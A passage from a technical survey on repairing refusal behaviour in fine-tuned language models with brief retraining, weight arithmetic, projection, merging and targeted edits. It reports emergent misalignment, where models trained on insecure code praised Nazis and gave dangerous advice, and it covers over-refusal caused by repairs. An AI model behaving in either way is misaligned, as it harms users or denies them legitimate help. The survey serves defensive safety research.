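The researchers also compared the directions in one refusal's gradient with those in the average gradient of all 256 refusals, on a scale where 1 means that the directions coincide. For the best general example, the overlap was between 0.85 and 0.94, so one refusal pushes the weights in much the same directions as the whole set. Some of the overlap may come from phrases that refusals often share, such as "I cannot", and the researchers report no comparison with harmless examples.

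They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of training steps needed is at most proportional to

r × (ℓ/μ) × log(starting error / target error)

Here *r* is the effective number of directions in which the loss curves sharply, ℓ is the steepest curvature and μ measures how quickly the gradient grows as the error grows. The number of parameters doesn't appear, which fits the finding that Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. However, the theorem is about the error on the training example, so it can't explain why learning one refusal makes the model refuse hundreds of other requests.

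### Ten examples, then fifty

Guo and colleagues provide evidence that small repairs also work after harmless fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training, with either 256 or 10,000 examples, until neither model answered any of the harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca's general instructions. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

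The repair did not undo the other damage from fine-tuning. In the Llama model with the most safety training, the 5,000 Alpaca examples had lowered the MMLU score from 63.1% to 27.6%, and after the repair it was 28.1%. The repair also lowered this model's score on BoolQ, the true-or-false reading test, from 66.5% to 55.8%, and the corresponding Qwen model's score from 78.6% to 65.5%. When the researchers had used LoRA for the Alpaca training, the repair changed BoolQ scores by less than a point. Repairing a model with fifty examples can therefore do harm, and may be more likely to if full-parameter training has already damaged the model.

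### How much safety training survives

These recoveries suggest that fine-tuning had suppressed refusal rather than erased it. Guo and colleagues' test with a fixed apology allows a closer check of this, because its two Llama models had received different amounts of extra safety training.

Both models started their answers with the same apology. The model trained on 10,000 extra safety examples then completed almost every refusal. Some of that training had evidently survived, and fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model began its answers. The model trained on only 256 extra examples still gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests after apologizing, so changing its opening words was not enough.

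The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into word predictions, a technique called the logit lens. They then calculated

margin = score of the strongest refusal word − score of the strongest compliance word

In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin of refusal over compliance never became positive. The model still had a tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to comply overrode it.

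Other work suggests that much of the damage is suppression, but not all of it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests whether steering activations along a chosen direction can restore refusal in models fine-tuned on small numbers of examples. The best result for a Llama model was a refusal rate of 37%, compared with 92% before fine-tuning. Repair training on a few examples can change the weights in ways that steering can't, which may be why it recovers more.

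### Needless refusals and partly helpful answers

The biggest gap in this evidence is that neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested their repaired models for over-refusal. The one-shot repair hardly changed the models' scores on tests of knowledge and conversation, so they had not started refusing everything. But those tests contain few harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process.

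These repairs may well cause some over-refusal. In every test of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen, the one-shot repair lowered the ASR below that of the original model, so it may have made the models more cautious than they were before fine-tuning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that training on harmful requests paired with refusals made models reject over 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful. The smallest model began to do this early in training, so stopping after a few updates may not prevent it.

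Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that over-refusal arises because a model learns to associate refusal with all the cues in a harmful request, including the harmless ones. In the one-shot example, these could include the words "security checks", so a repaired model might refuse to explain what happens at an airport. An owner could add a few such harmless questions, with helpful answers, to the repair data. This would take little effort, but the owner would still need to test for over-refusal to see whether it had worked.

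A bank may also want its model to give partial answers. One of the 256 candidate requests asks whether to put all of one's retirement savings into cryptocurrency. The example answer declines to advise and suggests a licensed adviser, but a useful banking assistant would explain the risk of putting everything into one asset.

The researchers' harmfulness scale, which runs from 1 (least harmful) to 5, can't give such an answer a better score than a refusal. A refusal scores 1, while a warning with some general information scores 2. The repaired Llama-2 model averaged a perfect 1.00, which is good for an owner who wants refusals but may be a sign that the model has become too blunt for one who wants safe and partly helpful answers. Teaching a model to give such answers requires examples of them, probably more than one, because the right amount of help varies with the request.

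### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from cases where a model merely stops refusing harmful requests.

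Two findings support the distinction between emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training on bad advice. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had no trained refusals to lose. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested misaligned models on harmful requests and saw little sign of a problem. An owner who measures only the ASR could therefore miss emergent misalignment completely. Researchers usually test for it by asking innocent questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counting malicious answers.

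Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, and found which of its 2.1 million features became more active after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. They then strengthened or weakened the leading candidates one at a time. The most influential feature normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, so they called it the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

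Their explanation is that the base model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, including malicious ones. A malicious character would write insecure code, so training on such code strengthens that character, and the model then shows the character's other behaviour too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature returned misaligned models to nearly their original behaviour.

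If a persona is responsible for the misalignment, a few good examples might be enough to weaken it. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, from one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead left a score of 0.5%.

The model retrained on health advice lost most of its broad misbehaviour, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. An owner should therefore use corrected examples from the same field as the faulty data, if they are available. Some other kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to normal after 180 steps.

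### Re-tests of the quick recovery

Two studies from 2026 give reason to doubt that this recovery is complete. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples realigned the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

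Rao and colleagues attribute much of the apparent rapid recovery to answer length. When they matched lengths, they still saw some realignment, but the protection against further bad training disappeared, which is their clearest result. They tested one model with eight questions, so their study doesn't overturn OpenAI's result. It shows that an irrelevant feature of the data can make a repair seem more robust than it is.

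Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour that the usual test misses. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers asked the same questions but requested answers formatted as Python code, which resembled the original training data, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher.

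That higher rate was only 0.41%, or roughly ten of 2,400 answers, so the repair had removed nearly all the misalignment. Mixing good data with bad from the start was much less effective. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o passed the standard test but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt resembled code. After any repair, the model's owner should repeat the safety tests with prompts written in the style of the fine-tuning data.

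Steering is a possible alternative to more training, but its results depend on the direction used. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial data raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's misalignment rate from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 21% and 24%, a much weaker recovery than Vetter and colleagues achieved with persona features.

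Many owners will never need to repair emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training earlier avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. An owner who has saved checkpoints from the original fine-tuning should test the earlier ones before attempting a repair.

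## Adding, projecting and merging weights

Every repair so far has involved training the fine-tuned model, even if only on a single refusal. An owner can also repair the model by editing its weights directly. Its weight matrices have the same shapes as those of the instruct model it came from, so the owner can subtract the instruct model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. The difference, called the update, contains every change fine-tuning made. The owner can then add a correction to the update, remove part of it, or mix it with the weights of a safer model. None of this trains the fine-tuned model, though some methods require the owner to train a second model first. The update contains the task skill as well as the damage to refusal, so a repair that is too strong removes both.

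### An example with two weights

In a hypothetical model with only two weights, one controls skill at the task and the other controls refusal. We can write each version of the model as its difference from the instruct model, which is then (0, 0). If fine-tuning produces the update (0.3, −0.2), the model has gained 0.3 in task skill and lost 0.2 in refusal. A perfect repair would give (0.3, 0).

In a real model, most weights affect many behaviours at once, and behaviour doesn't change in proportion to changes in the weights. The example shows how the arithmetic works, but it can't be used to predict how well a method will perform.

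### Adding a safety vector

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024) introduced RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". The owner first makes a less safe copy of the instruct model by training it to answer harmful questions. Subtracting this copy from the instruct model gives a safety vector, which the owner adds to the fine-tuned model:

safety vector = instruct model − less safe copy

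repaired model = fine-tuned model + λ × safety vector

The number λ sets the strength of the repair. Suppose the less safe copy in the example is (0.1, −0.4), so the safety vector is (−0.1, 0.4). With λ = 0.5, the repaired model is (0.25, 0). Refusal returns to its original level, and a sixth of the task gain is lost. With λ = 1, the result is (0.2, 0.2), and the model is more likely to refuse than the instruct model was, so it may start refusing harmless requests. With λ = 3, the result is (0, 1), and none of the task gain is left.

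Subtracting the base model from the instruct model would avoid the extra training, but that difference also contains everything the model learned about following instructions. Bhardwaj and colleagues made their less safe copy with only 100 harmful questions and answers. An owner who makes such a copy should delete it afterwards or keep it secure, because it will help with harmful requests. Anyone with the safety vector can also recreate the copy by subtracting the vector from the instruct model.

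The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets, covering programming, school mathematics, and general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi. With λ = 0.5 throughout, RESTA lowered the average ASR on three collections of harmful questions from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA fine-tuning, and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full-parameter fine-tuning. The original model's rate was also 1.5%. The rate after LoRA fine-tuning was 6.2% without DARE, an extra step that sets a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate.

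The repair reduced task performance only slightly. For example, the LoRA model trained on programming solved 24 of 164 test problems after the repair, compared with 26 before it. But the safety vector came from English questions and was less effective in other languages. On Vietnamese questions, the ASR of the LoRA models fell from 53.6% to 27.4%, still far above the original model's 10.2%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from one old model and later tests showed larger drops in performance. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) applied RESTA to a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic. The model's accuracy fell from 63% to 25%, and it still gave unsafe replies to about two-thirds of the requests in AdvBench. They used λ = 1, twice the strength in the original paper, so the test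 was harsher than necessary. But the same strength lowered a Qwen model's accuracy by only 5 points and made 94% of its replies safe, so a value of λ that works well for one model can badly damage another.

### Keeping only the main components

Zhou and colleagues argue that a safety vector contains unwanted changes that weaken other abilities. Their method, LSSF, tries to remove these before adding the vector. They gave the instruct model 128 harmful requests, each with the model's own refusal, and recorded the outputs of every linear layer. They then found the directions in which each layer's outputs varied most. If *S* is the safety vector for one layer and the columns of *U* are the strongest *r* of these directions, then LSSF adds

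UUᵀS instead of S

This keeps only the part of the correction that changes the layer's output along those directions. The method also puts extra emphasis on the strongest directions. In the two-weight example, it would ideally remove the −0.1 from the safety vector and keep the 0.4. Adding half of the result would give (0.3, 0), the perfect repair.

The number of directions varies from layer to layer. If *pᵢ* is the share of the outputs' total energy in direction *i*, the method calculates

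Hᵣ = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ)

and keeps adding directions until *Hᵣ* exceeds a set share of its value for all the directions. This rule is less selective than it may appear. Suppose three directions hold 70%, 20% and 10% of the energy. The first two hold 90% of the energy but only 71% of *H*, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps all three. At that threshold, the shares of directions kept in two matrices of one Llama layer differed by more than 30 percentage points, so at least one matrix kept over 30% of its directions. That is hardly a low-rank correction.

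The results are nevertheless good. On the Yahoo Answers task, the repaired Llama model scored 64%, and 99% to 100% of its replies to three collections of harmful requests were safe, compared with 4% to 49% before the repair. The repaired Qwen model did equally well and kept its accuracy of 68%. The tests were demanding because the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. After full-parameter training on medical conversations, LSSF lowered a score for overlap with reference answers from 0.44 to 0.42 in both models, while RESTA lowered it to 0.34 for Qwen and 0.18 for Llama.

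The best evidence for trimming the vector comes from another experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues used LoRA to train the intact Llama model on a dataset of attacks. The share of safe replies on AdvBench rose from 87% to 99%, but the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, dropped from 81.7% to 45.8%. When they instead added only the main components of the resulting weight change to the intact model, it was just as safe and scored 82.4% on IFEval. Most of the loss in instruction-following evidently came from parts of the change that were not needed for safety.

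This seems to conflict with the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that removing the directions linked to harmfulness also removed mathematical skill. But Ponkshe and colleagues took their directions from the changes that safety training made to the weights, while LSSF takes them from the layers' outputs during refusals. The outputs may be a better guide to what refusal requires.

### Scaling the correction to the task

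Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, change both how the owner makes the safety vector and how the owner sets its strength. In ordinary training, the effect of changing one weight depends on the changes to others, so there is no guarantee that two sets of changes will work when added together. EnchTable therefore trains the less safe copy on a straight-line approximation of the model:

output with new weights ≈ output with old weights + (change in weights) × (gradient at the old weights)

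Under this approximation, the effects of separate changes add up, as the method requires. The researchers made the vector on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory.

EnchTable sets a separate strength for each layer *i*:

λᵢ = β × (|T| / |S|) × e^(−sᵢ)

Here |T| is the size of the fine-tuning update, |S| is the size of the safety vector, and *sᵢ* measures how much their main directions overlap in that layer. With the default β of 0.1, the correction is never more than a tenth of the size of the update. It is smallest in the layers where it would interfere most with the task.

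The method was applied to three public models based on Llama-3-8B. The table shows the average share of unsafe replies on four collections of harmful requests. The ranges for EnchTable cover three versions, which corrected the attention blocks, the MLP blocks or both.

| Model | Fine-tuned | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80.2% | 2.0% | 1.9–4.6% |
| Mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.6–1.8% |
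| Medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.2–0.9% |

RESTA worked about as well as EnchTable on the programming model but made the medical model less safe than before the repair. With EnchTable, the medical model's accuracy on exam questions was 73.8%, compared with 73.7% before. Correcting both kinds of block gave the highest unsafe rate in all three models, so changing more of a model doesn't necessarily make it safer.

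### Projecting the update

Projection keeps the part of an update that lies along chosen directions and removes the rest. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, take those directions from the difference between the instruct model and the base model, so the method needs no safety data and no second training run. For each layer with an adapter, they calculate

V = instruct weights − base weights

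C = VVᵀ / |V|

similarity = cos(CΔ, Δ)

where Δ is the adapter's update and |V| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *V*. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, they replace Δ with *C*Δ. Otherwise they leave the layer alone. The idea is that an update that deviates from the directions of the original alignment is more likely to have damaged safety.

In the two-weight example, suppose the base model is the same as the less safe copy, so *V* = (−0.1, 0.4). Then |V| is 0.41 and *C*Δ is (0.03, −0.11). The repair restores almost half of the lost refusal but removes nine-tenths of the task gain. It applies only if the threshold is above the similarity, which is 0.74 here, so a threshold of 0.35 would leave the damage unrepaired.

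The similarity test also always gives an update and its exact opposite the same score. If one of them weakened refusal, the other would presumably strengthen it, but Safe LoRA would treat them alike.

The method may therefore work for a simpler reason than the one Hsu and colleagues give. Multiplying an update by *C* can change its size as well as its direction. If safety training changed a layer only slightly, then *V* is small and *C*Δ is close to zero, which returns the layer almost to its original state. The main results fit this explanation. When Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and projected every layer, the ASR fell from 95.8% to 3.0%, the same as the original model's. The repaired model scored 6.34 out of 10 for conversation and the original scored 6.31, so deleting the adapter would have given almost the same result.

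The paper also describes an exact projection, which replaces *C* with V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. In the example, this would give (0.06, −0.26), which makes refusal lower than it was before the repair. For square matrices, like the attention matrices in Llama-2-7B, the formula either equals the identity matrix, which changes nothing, or is undefined because VᵀV has no inverse. The paper still reports good results with this projection, perhaps because of rounding or an approximate inverse, but those results can't be evidence for the theory.

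In a test more useful to owners, the researchers fine-tuned the same Llama model on a real task, summarising conversations, with 100 harmful examples added to the data. With a threshold of 0.35, they changed only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices. The ASR fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the score for overlap with reference summaries fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%, well above the original model's 34%. With Llama-3-8B, they had to project about 35% of the layers, and the ASR fell from 20.6% to 10.3%. Changing a few layers can therefore be enough, but the right number depends on the model.

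### An independent test of Safe LoRA

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who found that judge models often misread one-word answers, also compared Safe LoRA with ordinary LoRA. The table covers the two tasks for which they trained models to write out their reasoning. Each cell gives the rates for the original, LoRA and Safe LoRA models. For both methods, they chose the settings with the highest accuracy, as most owners would.

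| Task and model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 1B | 9.7% → 35.8% → 32.7% | 9.4% → 11.2% → 7.2% |
| Mathematics, Llama 8B | 45.9% → 68.5% → 67.8% | 5.1% → 6.9% → 3.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 4B | 57.7% → 72.8% → 79.1% | 27.0% → 8.5% → 6.9% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 8B | 44.4% → 76.8% → 81.6% | 6.8% → 7.0% → 5.9% |
| Science, Llama 1B | 26.1% → 55.4% → 47.4% | 9.4% → 10.8% → 8.3% |
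| Science, Llama 8B | 48.1% → 74.1% → 69.9% | 5.1% → 3.6% → 6.7% |
| Science, Qwen 4B | 29.5% → 75.3% → 76.8% | 27.0% → 14.2% → 8.3% |
| Science, Qwen 8B | 23.7% → 77.7% → 75.9% | 6.8% → 5.7% → 9.7% |

In mathematics, Safe LoRA made all four models safer and raised the accuracy of the Qwen models, perhaps by undoing some overfitting. In science, where fine-tuning had not harmed the safety of either 8-billion-parameter model, it made both less accurate and less safe. An owner should therefore confirm that a model has lost safety before applying any of these methods.

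When the settings are chosen for safety instead, a strong repair can undo most of the improvement from fine-tuning. The safest version of the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to only 2.5% of requests, but its accuracy in mathematics was 49.7%, less than 4 points above the original model's.

Wu and colleagues found a much worse failure when they used Safe LoRA on the public mathematics model. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 77.8% to 3.6%, and its unsafe rate rose from 47.1% to 57.6%. The model's developers appear to have started from the base model rather than the instruct model. If so, shrinking the update would move the model back towards the base model, which has neither the task skill nor any safety training. Safe LoRA suits models fine-tuned from a safe instruct model, so owners of downloaded models should check what theirs was fine-tuned from.

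### Choosing individual changes

Safe LoRA treats each layer as a whole, but one layer may contain both useful and harmful changes. *Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selects among individual weight changes instead. It estimates how much each change damages safety and keeps the combination that improves task performance most without exceeding a limit on total damage. It then adds a correction to make up for the remaining damage.

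In the two-weight example, the method would keep the 0.3 and discard the −0.2, which is the perfect repair. Real changes are harder to sort because a single change may both improve performance on the task and weaken refusal. A strict limit would also discard many changes needed for the task.

*Safe Delta* reports that its method preserved safety on four datasets without reducing the gains from harmless fine-tuning data. But in a July 2026 re-test, task performance collapsed under both Safe Delta and Safe LoRA.

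### Merging with a safety-tuned copy

Projection can only remove things from a model, whereas merging can bring in safety training from elsewhere. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same similarity test as Safe LoRA to find the layers that deviate. Instead of projecting those layers, they mix them with layers from a safety-tuned copy, which they make by training an adapter for the instruct model on harmful requests paired with safe replies:

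merged update = a × task update + (1 − a) × safety update

The number *a* is the fine-tuned model's share of the merged weights. Suppose the safety-tuned copy in the example is (0, 0.2). With *a* = 0.5, the merged model is (0.15, 0), which restores refusal but halves the task gain. With *a* = 0.8, it is (0.24, −0.12), which keeps more of the task gain but leaves more of the damage to refusal.

The researchers fine-tuned two instruct models, each on school mathematics and on questions about medical research. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful replies on DirectHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests.

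| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 22.7%, 5.0% | 27.4%, 27.8% | 24.9%, 7.5% | 26.2%, 10.2% | 27.0%, 7.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 55.2%, 5.0% | 72.6%, 12.5% | 57.1%, 5.8% | 71.4%, 10.7% | 72.2%, 8.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, mathematics | 58.4%, 18.2% | 70.1%, 25.3% | 60.7%, 18.8% | 74.4%, 22.3% | 72.9%, 8.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, medicine | 73.6%, 18.2% | 79.6%, 26.0% | 75.8%, 18.5% | 82.8%, 19.5% | 80.3%, 8.5% |

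RESTA returned both the safety and the accuracy of the medical Llama model to near their levels before fine-tuning, in effect cancelling it. Safe LoRA preserved task performance but left more of the damage to safety. SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the task gain in every case and made both Qwen models much safer than the original instruct model.

Safe LoRA couldn't have done the same by returning layers to their original state, because the original Qwen model gave harmful replies to 18.2% of the requests. The safety-tuned copy, trained on 500 examples, gave harmful replies to only 6.8%. Merging can therefore help an owner whose instruct model was never very safe.

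SafeMERGE's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated. Djuhera and colleagues tried copies trained on 100 to 2,500 safety examples and chose the one that was safest on DirectHarm and one other collection, the same two tests they used for the final comparison. They also had two settings to adjust, the threshold and the share *a*, while Safe LoRA has only one. The best balance usually came with *a* between 0.6 and 0.9.

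They also tested mixing 2,500 safety examples into the original fine-tuning data. For Llama's mathematics task, this was as safe as SafeMERGE, but accuracy was one point lower. For its medical task, harmful replies fell only from 12.5% to 12.2%. The medical dataset is far larger, so the safety examples made up only about 1% of the mix. Merging avoids this dilution because the owner trains the safety-tuned copy separately.

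### Averaging with the original model

The simplest method needs only the fine-tuned model and the instruct model it came from. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, take a weighted average of the two:

merged model = a × fine-tuned model + (1 − a) × instruct model

For a model fine-tuned with LoRA, this is the same as multiplying the adapter's correction by *a*. An owner who has kept the adapter as a separate file can do this by changing only the constant α, which sets the adapter's strength.

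Farn and colleagues point out that few owners have safety data as good as the developer's, which are rarely available. Averaging weights reuses the developer's safety training without needing those data.

In the two-weight example, an equal average gives (0.15, −0.1), which halves both the damage and the task gain. The measured results for Llama-3-8B are much better than this example suggests. The table shows the ASR on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, and scores between 0 and 1 on the four tasks. The original model's ASR was 1.2%.

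| Task | ASR, fine-tuned → averaged | Task score, original → fine-tuned → averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 14.8% → 6.4% | 0.61 → 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Medical conversation | 38.9% → 4.1% | 0.52 → 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Programming | 11.7% → 4.3% | 0.72 → 0.74 → 0.75 |
| Using software tools | 3.5% → 2.4% | 0.93 → 0.96 → 0.96 |

Averaging lost none of the task performance. The best value of *a* was around 0.5 to 0.6, so the second half of the change in the weights had apparently added little skill but harmed safety a lot. An averaged model can also be safer than both of the models it combines. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 5.9% for the original model, 9.8% for the fine-tuned model and only 1.9% for the averaged model.

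The medical scores are weak evidence of the quality of the advice, because they measure similarity to reference answers and vary only between 0.52 and 0.58 across all the methods tested. An averaged model could give worse medical advice without scoring lower. In the other three tasks, fine-tuning had raised the score by at most 0.07, so averaging had little improvement to undo. Averaging may reduce performance more when a model has learned something new and difficult.

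More elaborate ways of averaging did no better. On the medical task, two of them left ASRs of 24.3% and 23.4%. The researchers chose *a* for each method separately by its task score, so the different values of *a* may explain some of the gap.

### Materials and settings

Every method here needs the exact version of the instruct model that was fine-tuned, because the difference from any other version would include changes unrelated to the fine-tuning. The table lists what else the owner needs, the settings the researchers used or recommended, and the result of making the repair as strong as possible.

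| Method | Also needed | Strength | At full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | About 100 harmful questions with harmful answers | λ = 0.5 | The safety vector overwhelms the task |
| LSSF | 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, and 128 with refusals | Threshold of 0.9 for directions, and a weight of 1.5 on the strongest | The method keeps the whole safety vector, as RESTA does |
| EnchTable | Harmful questions with harmful answers, and the model from which fine-tuning started | β = 0.1 | The safety vector overwhelms the task |
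| Safe LoRA | The base model | τ = 0.35 for Llama-2 | Every layer loses most of its update |
| Safe Delta | Safety examples | A limit on total damage | Few of the task's changes remain |
| SafeMERGE | The base model, and 100 to 2,500 safety examples | *a* = 0.6 to 0.9, with a threshold τ | The safety-tuned copy replaces the deviating layers |
| Averaging | Nothing else | *a* = 0.5 to 0.6 | Only the instruct model remains |

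The published settings are only a starting point, because the same strength had very different effects on different models. Trying another strength requires no further training, so the owner can make several versions, such as RESTA with λ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and test each one. The best choice is usually the weakest repair that brings the ASR down to an acceptable level. If the task score has also fallen back towards the instruct model's, the repair is mostly undoing the fine-tuning.

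The owner should also measure over-refusal at each strength, because the papers on RESTA, LSSF, SafeMERGE and averaging don't report it.

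## Changing only the weights that carry refusal

Averaging a fine-tuned model with its instruct model changes every weight that fine-tuning changed, and Safe LoRA treats each layer as a whole. If refusal depends on a small part of the model, an owner should be able to find that part and change nothing else. Several methods attempt this with little computing, but how well they work depends on how accurately they identify the right weights.

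### Removing or replacing weights

The simplest edit sets the harmful weights to zero. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, look for them by running 2,000 harmful questions with harmful answers through the fine-tuned model. They give each weight a score, averaged over the examples:

score = |weight| × size of the input that the weight multiplies

They then set the highest-scoring 20% of weights to zero, or 5% for a model trained on mathematics. In their main test, they fine-tuned a Llama-2 model to classify film reviews and varied the share of harmful examples in the data from none to half. On average, pruning lowered the rate of harmful answers from 73.5% to 60.9% and accuracy from 95.0% to 93.1%.

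When the data contained no harmful examples, the rate was 52.3% without pruning and 52.9% with it, so Antidote did not help the kind of model an honest owner is most likely to have. This may be partly because Antidote scores weights using only harmful text, so weights that matter for writing any English sentence also score highly. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2025) describes a gentler approach that removes only the unsafe changes made by fine-tuning and adjusts the remaining changes to compensate.

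Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, replace damaged weights instead of deleting them. They take the replacements from a reference model that is safer than the original. To make it, they train a model on 2,000 harmful questions with harmless answers, train it further on 2,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and then extrapolate:

reference = 1.9 × (model after both stages) − 0.9 × (model after the first stage)

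The method moves the weights further in the direction the second stage moved them. For example, a weight that was 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 after the second is 0.78 in the reference.

Yi and colleagues then run safety examples through the reference model and find the directions in which each layer's outputs are strongest. They keep the part of the weights that produces output in those directions and select the largest 20% of its entries. They call these entries neurons, although each is a single number in an adapter matrix. Finally, they compare the entries with those in the fine-tuned model and copy them into it, mainly in the layers that differ most.

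The method lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 61.1% to 22.8%, without reducing accuracy, in a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters trained on film reviews mixed with 1% to 30% harmful examples. Safe LoRA lowered the rate only to 53.1%. A control experiment supports how the method chooses which entries to copy. With 5% harmful examples, copying the selected entries lowered the rate from 56.6% to 20.4%, while copying randomly chosen ones lowered it only to 46.1%.

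The main obstacle for an owner is getting the reference model. Yi and colleagues did the safety training themselves, so they had the model from before and after it. Someone who downloads an instruct model usually gets only the finished version.

### How SPECTRA works

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, strengthen refusal by adding to the weights. Their method, SPECTRA, needs the original instruct model and sets of harmful and harmless prompts, but no training. It has three steps:

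1. Calculate the refusal direction *r* in the original model. The researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and chose among the candidate directions with 32 more of each.
2. Run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and record the outputs of a weight matrix *W*. Find the ρ directions in which these outputs are strongest, and make them the columns of a matrix *U*. The projection Π = *UU*ᵀ keeps the part of an output that lies along these directions and removes the rest.
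3. Replace *W* with

W′ = W + α r rᵀ ΠW

SPECTRA changes at most two matrices in a single layer, the output matrices of the attention block and the MLP block. α sets the strength of the edit.

To see what the edit does, take any input *x* and call the matrix's old output *h* = *Wx*. The new output is

W′x = Wx + α r rᵀ ΠWx = h + βr, where β = α rᵀΠh

Since rᵀΠh is a single number, the edit adds a multiple of the refusal direction to the output, as steering does. Ordinary steering adds the same multiple for every request, but here the multiple depends on *h*, so it can be large for a harmful request and close to zero for a harmless one.

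Suppose that outputs have only two components, and that *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.5. Harmful prompts produce outputs mainly along the first component, so Π keeps that component and sets the second to zero.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Old output *h* | (5, 1) | (0, 5) |
| Πh | (5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| β | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0 |
| New output | (5.9, 2.2) | (0, 5) |
| β without Π | 0.5 × 3.8 = 1.9 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

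The edit pushes the harmful request towards refusal and doesn't affect the harmless one. Without Π, it would push the harmless request slightly harder than the harmful one. The formula doesn't guarantee a push towards refusal, though. If the first component of *h* were −5, β would be negative and the edit would weaken refusal.

In the experiments, Π was much less selective than in this example. It kept between half and three-quarters of the possible directions, so a typical harmless output would also pass through it largely intact. Leaving Π out made little difference in the one case that can be compared. On the medical Llama model, one automated attack succeeded 31% of the time before any edit, 4% after an edit without Π, and 6% after SPECTRA. The two edits were applied at different strengths, and Chhabra and colleagues don't report over-refusal for the version without Π, so the value of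 Π remains unproven.

The published values of the strength, α, run from 0.01 to 0.1. If *r* has length 1, an α of 0.01 can change a matrix's output by at most 1% of its size, which seems too little to explain the large effects below. The researchers may have used a longer *r*, so an owner should search for a suitable α instead of copying theirs.

### Why the original model's direction works better

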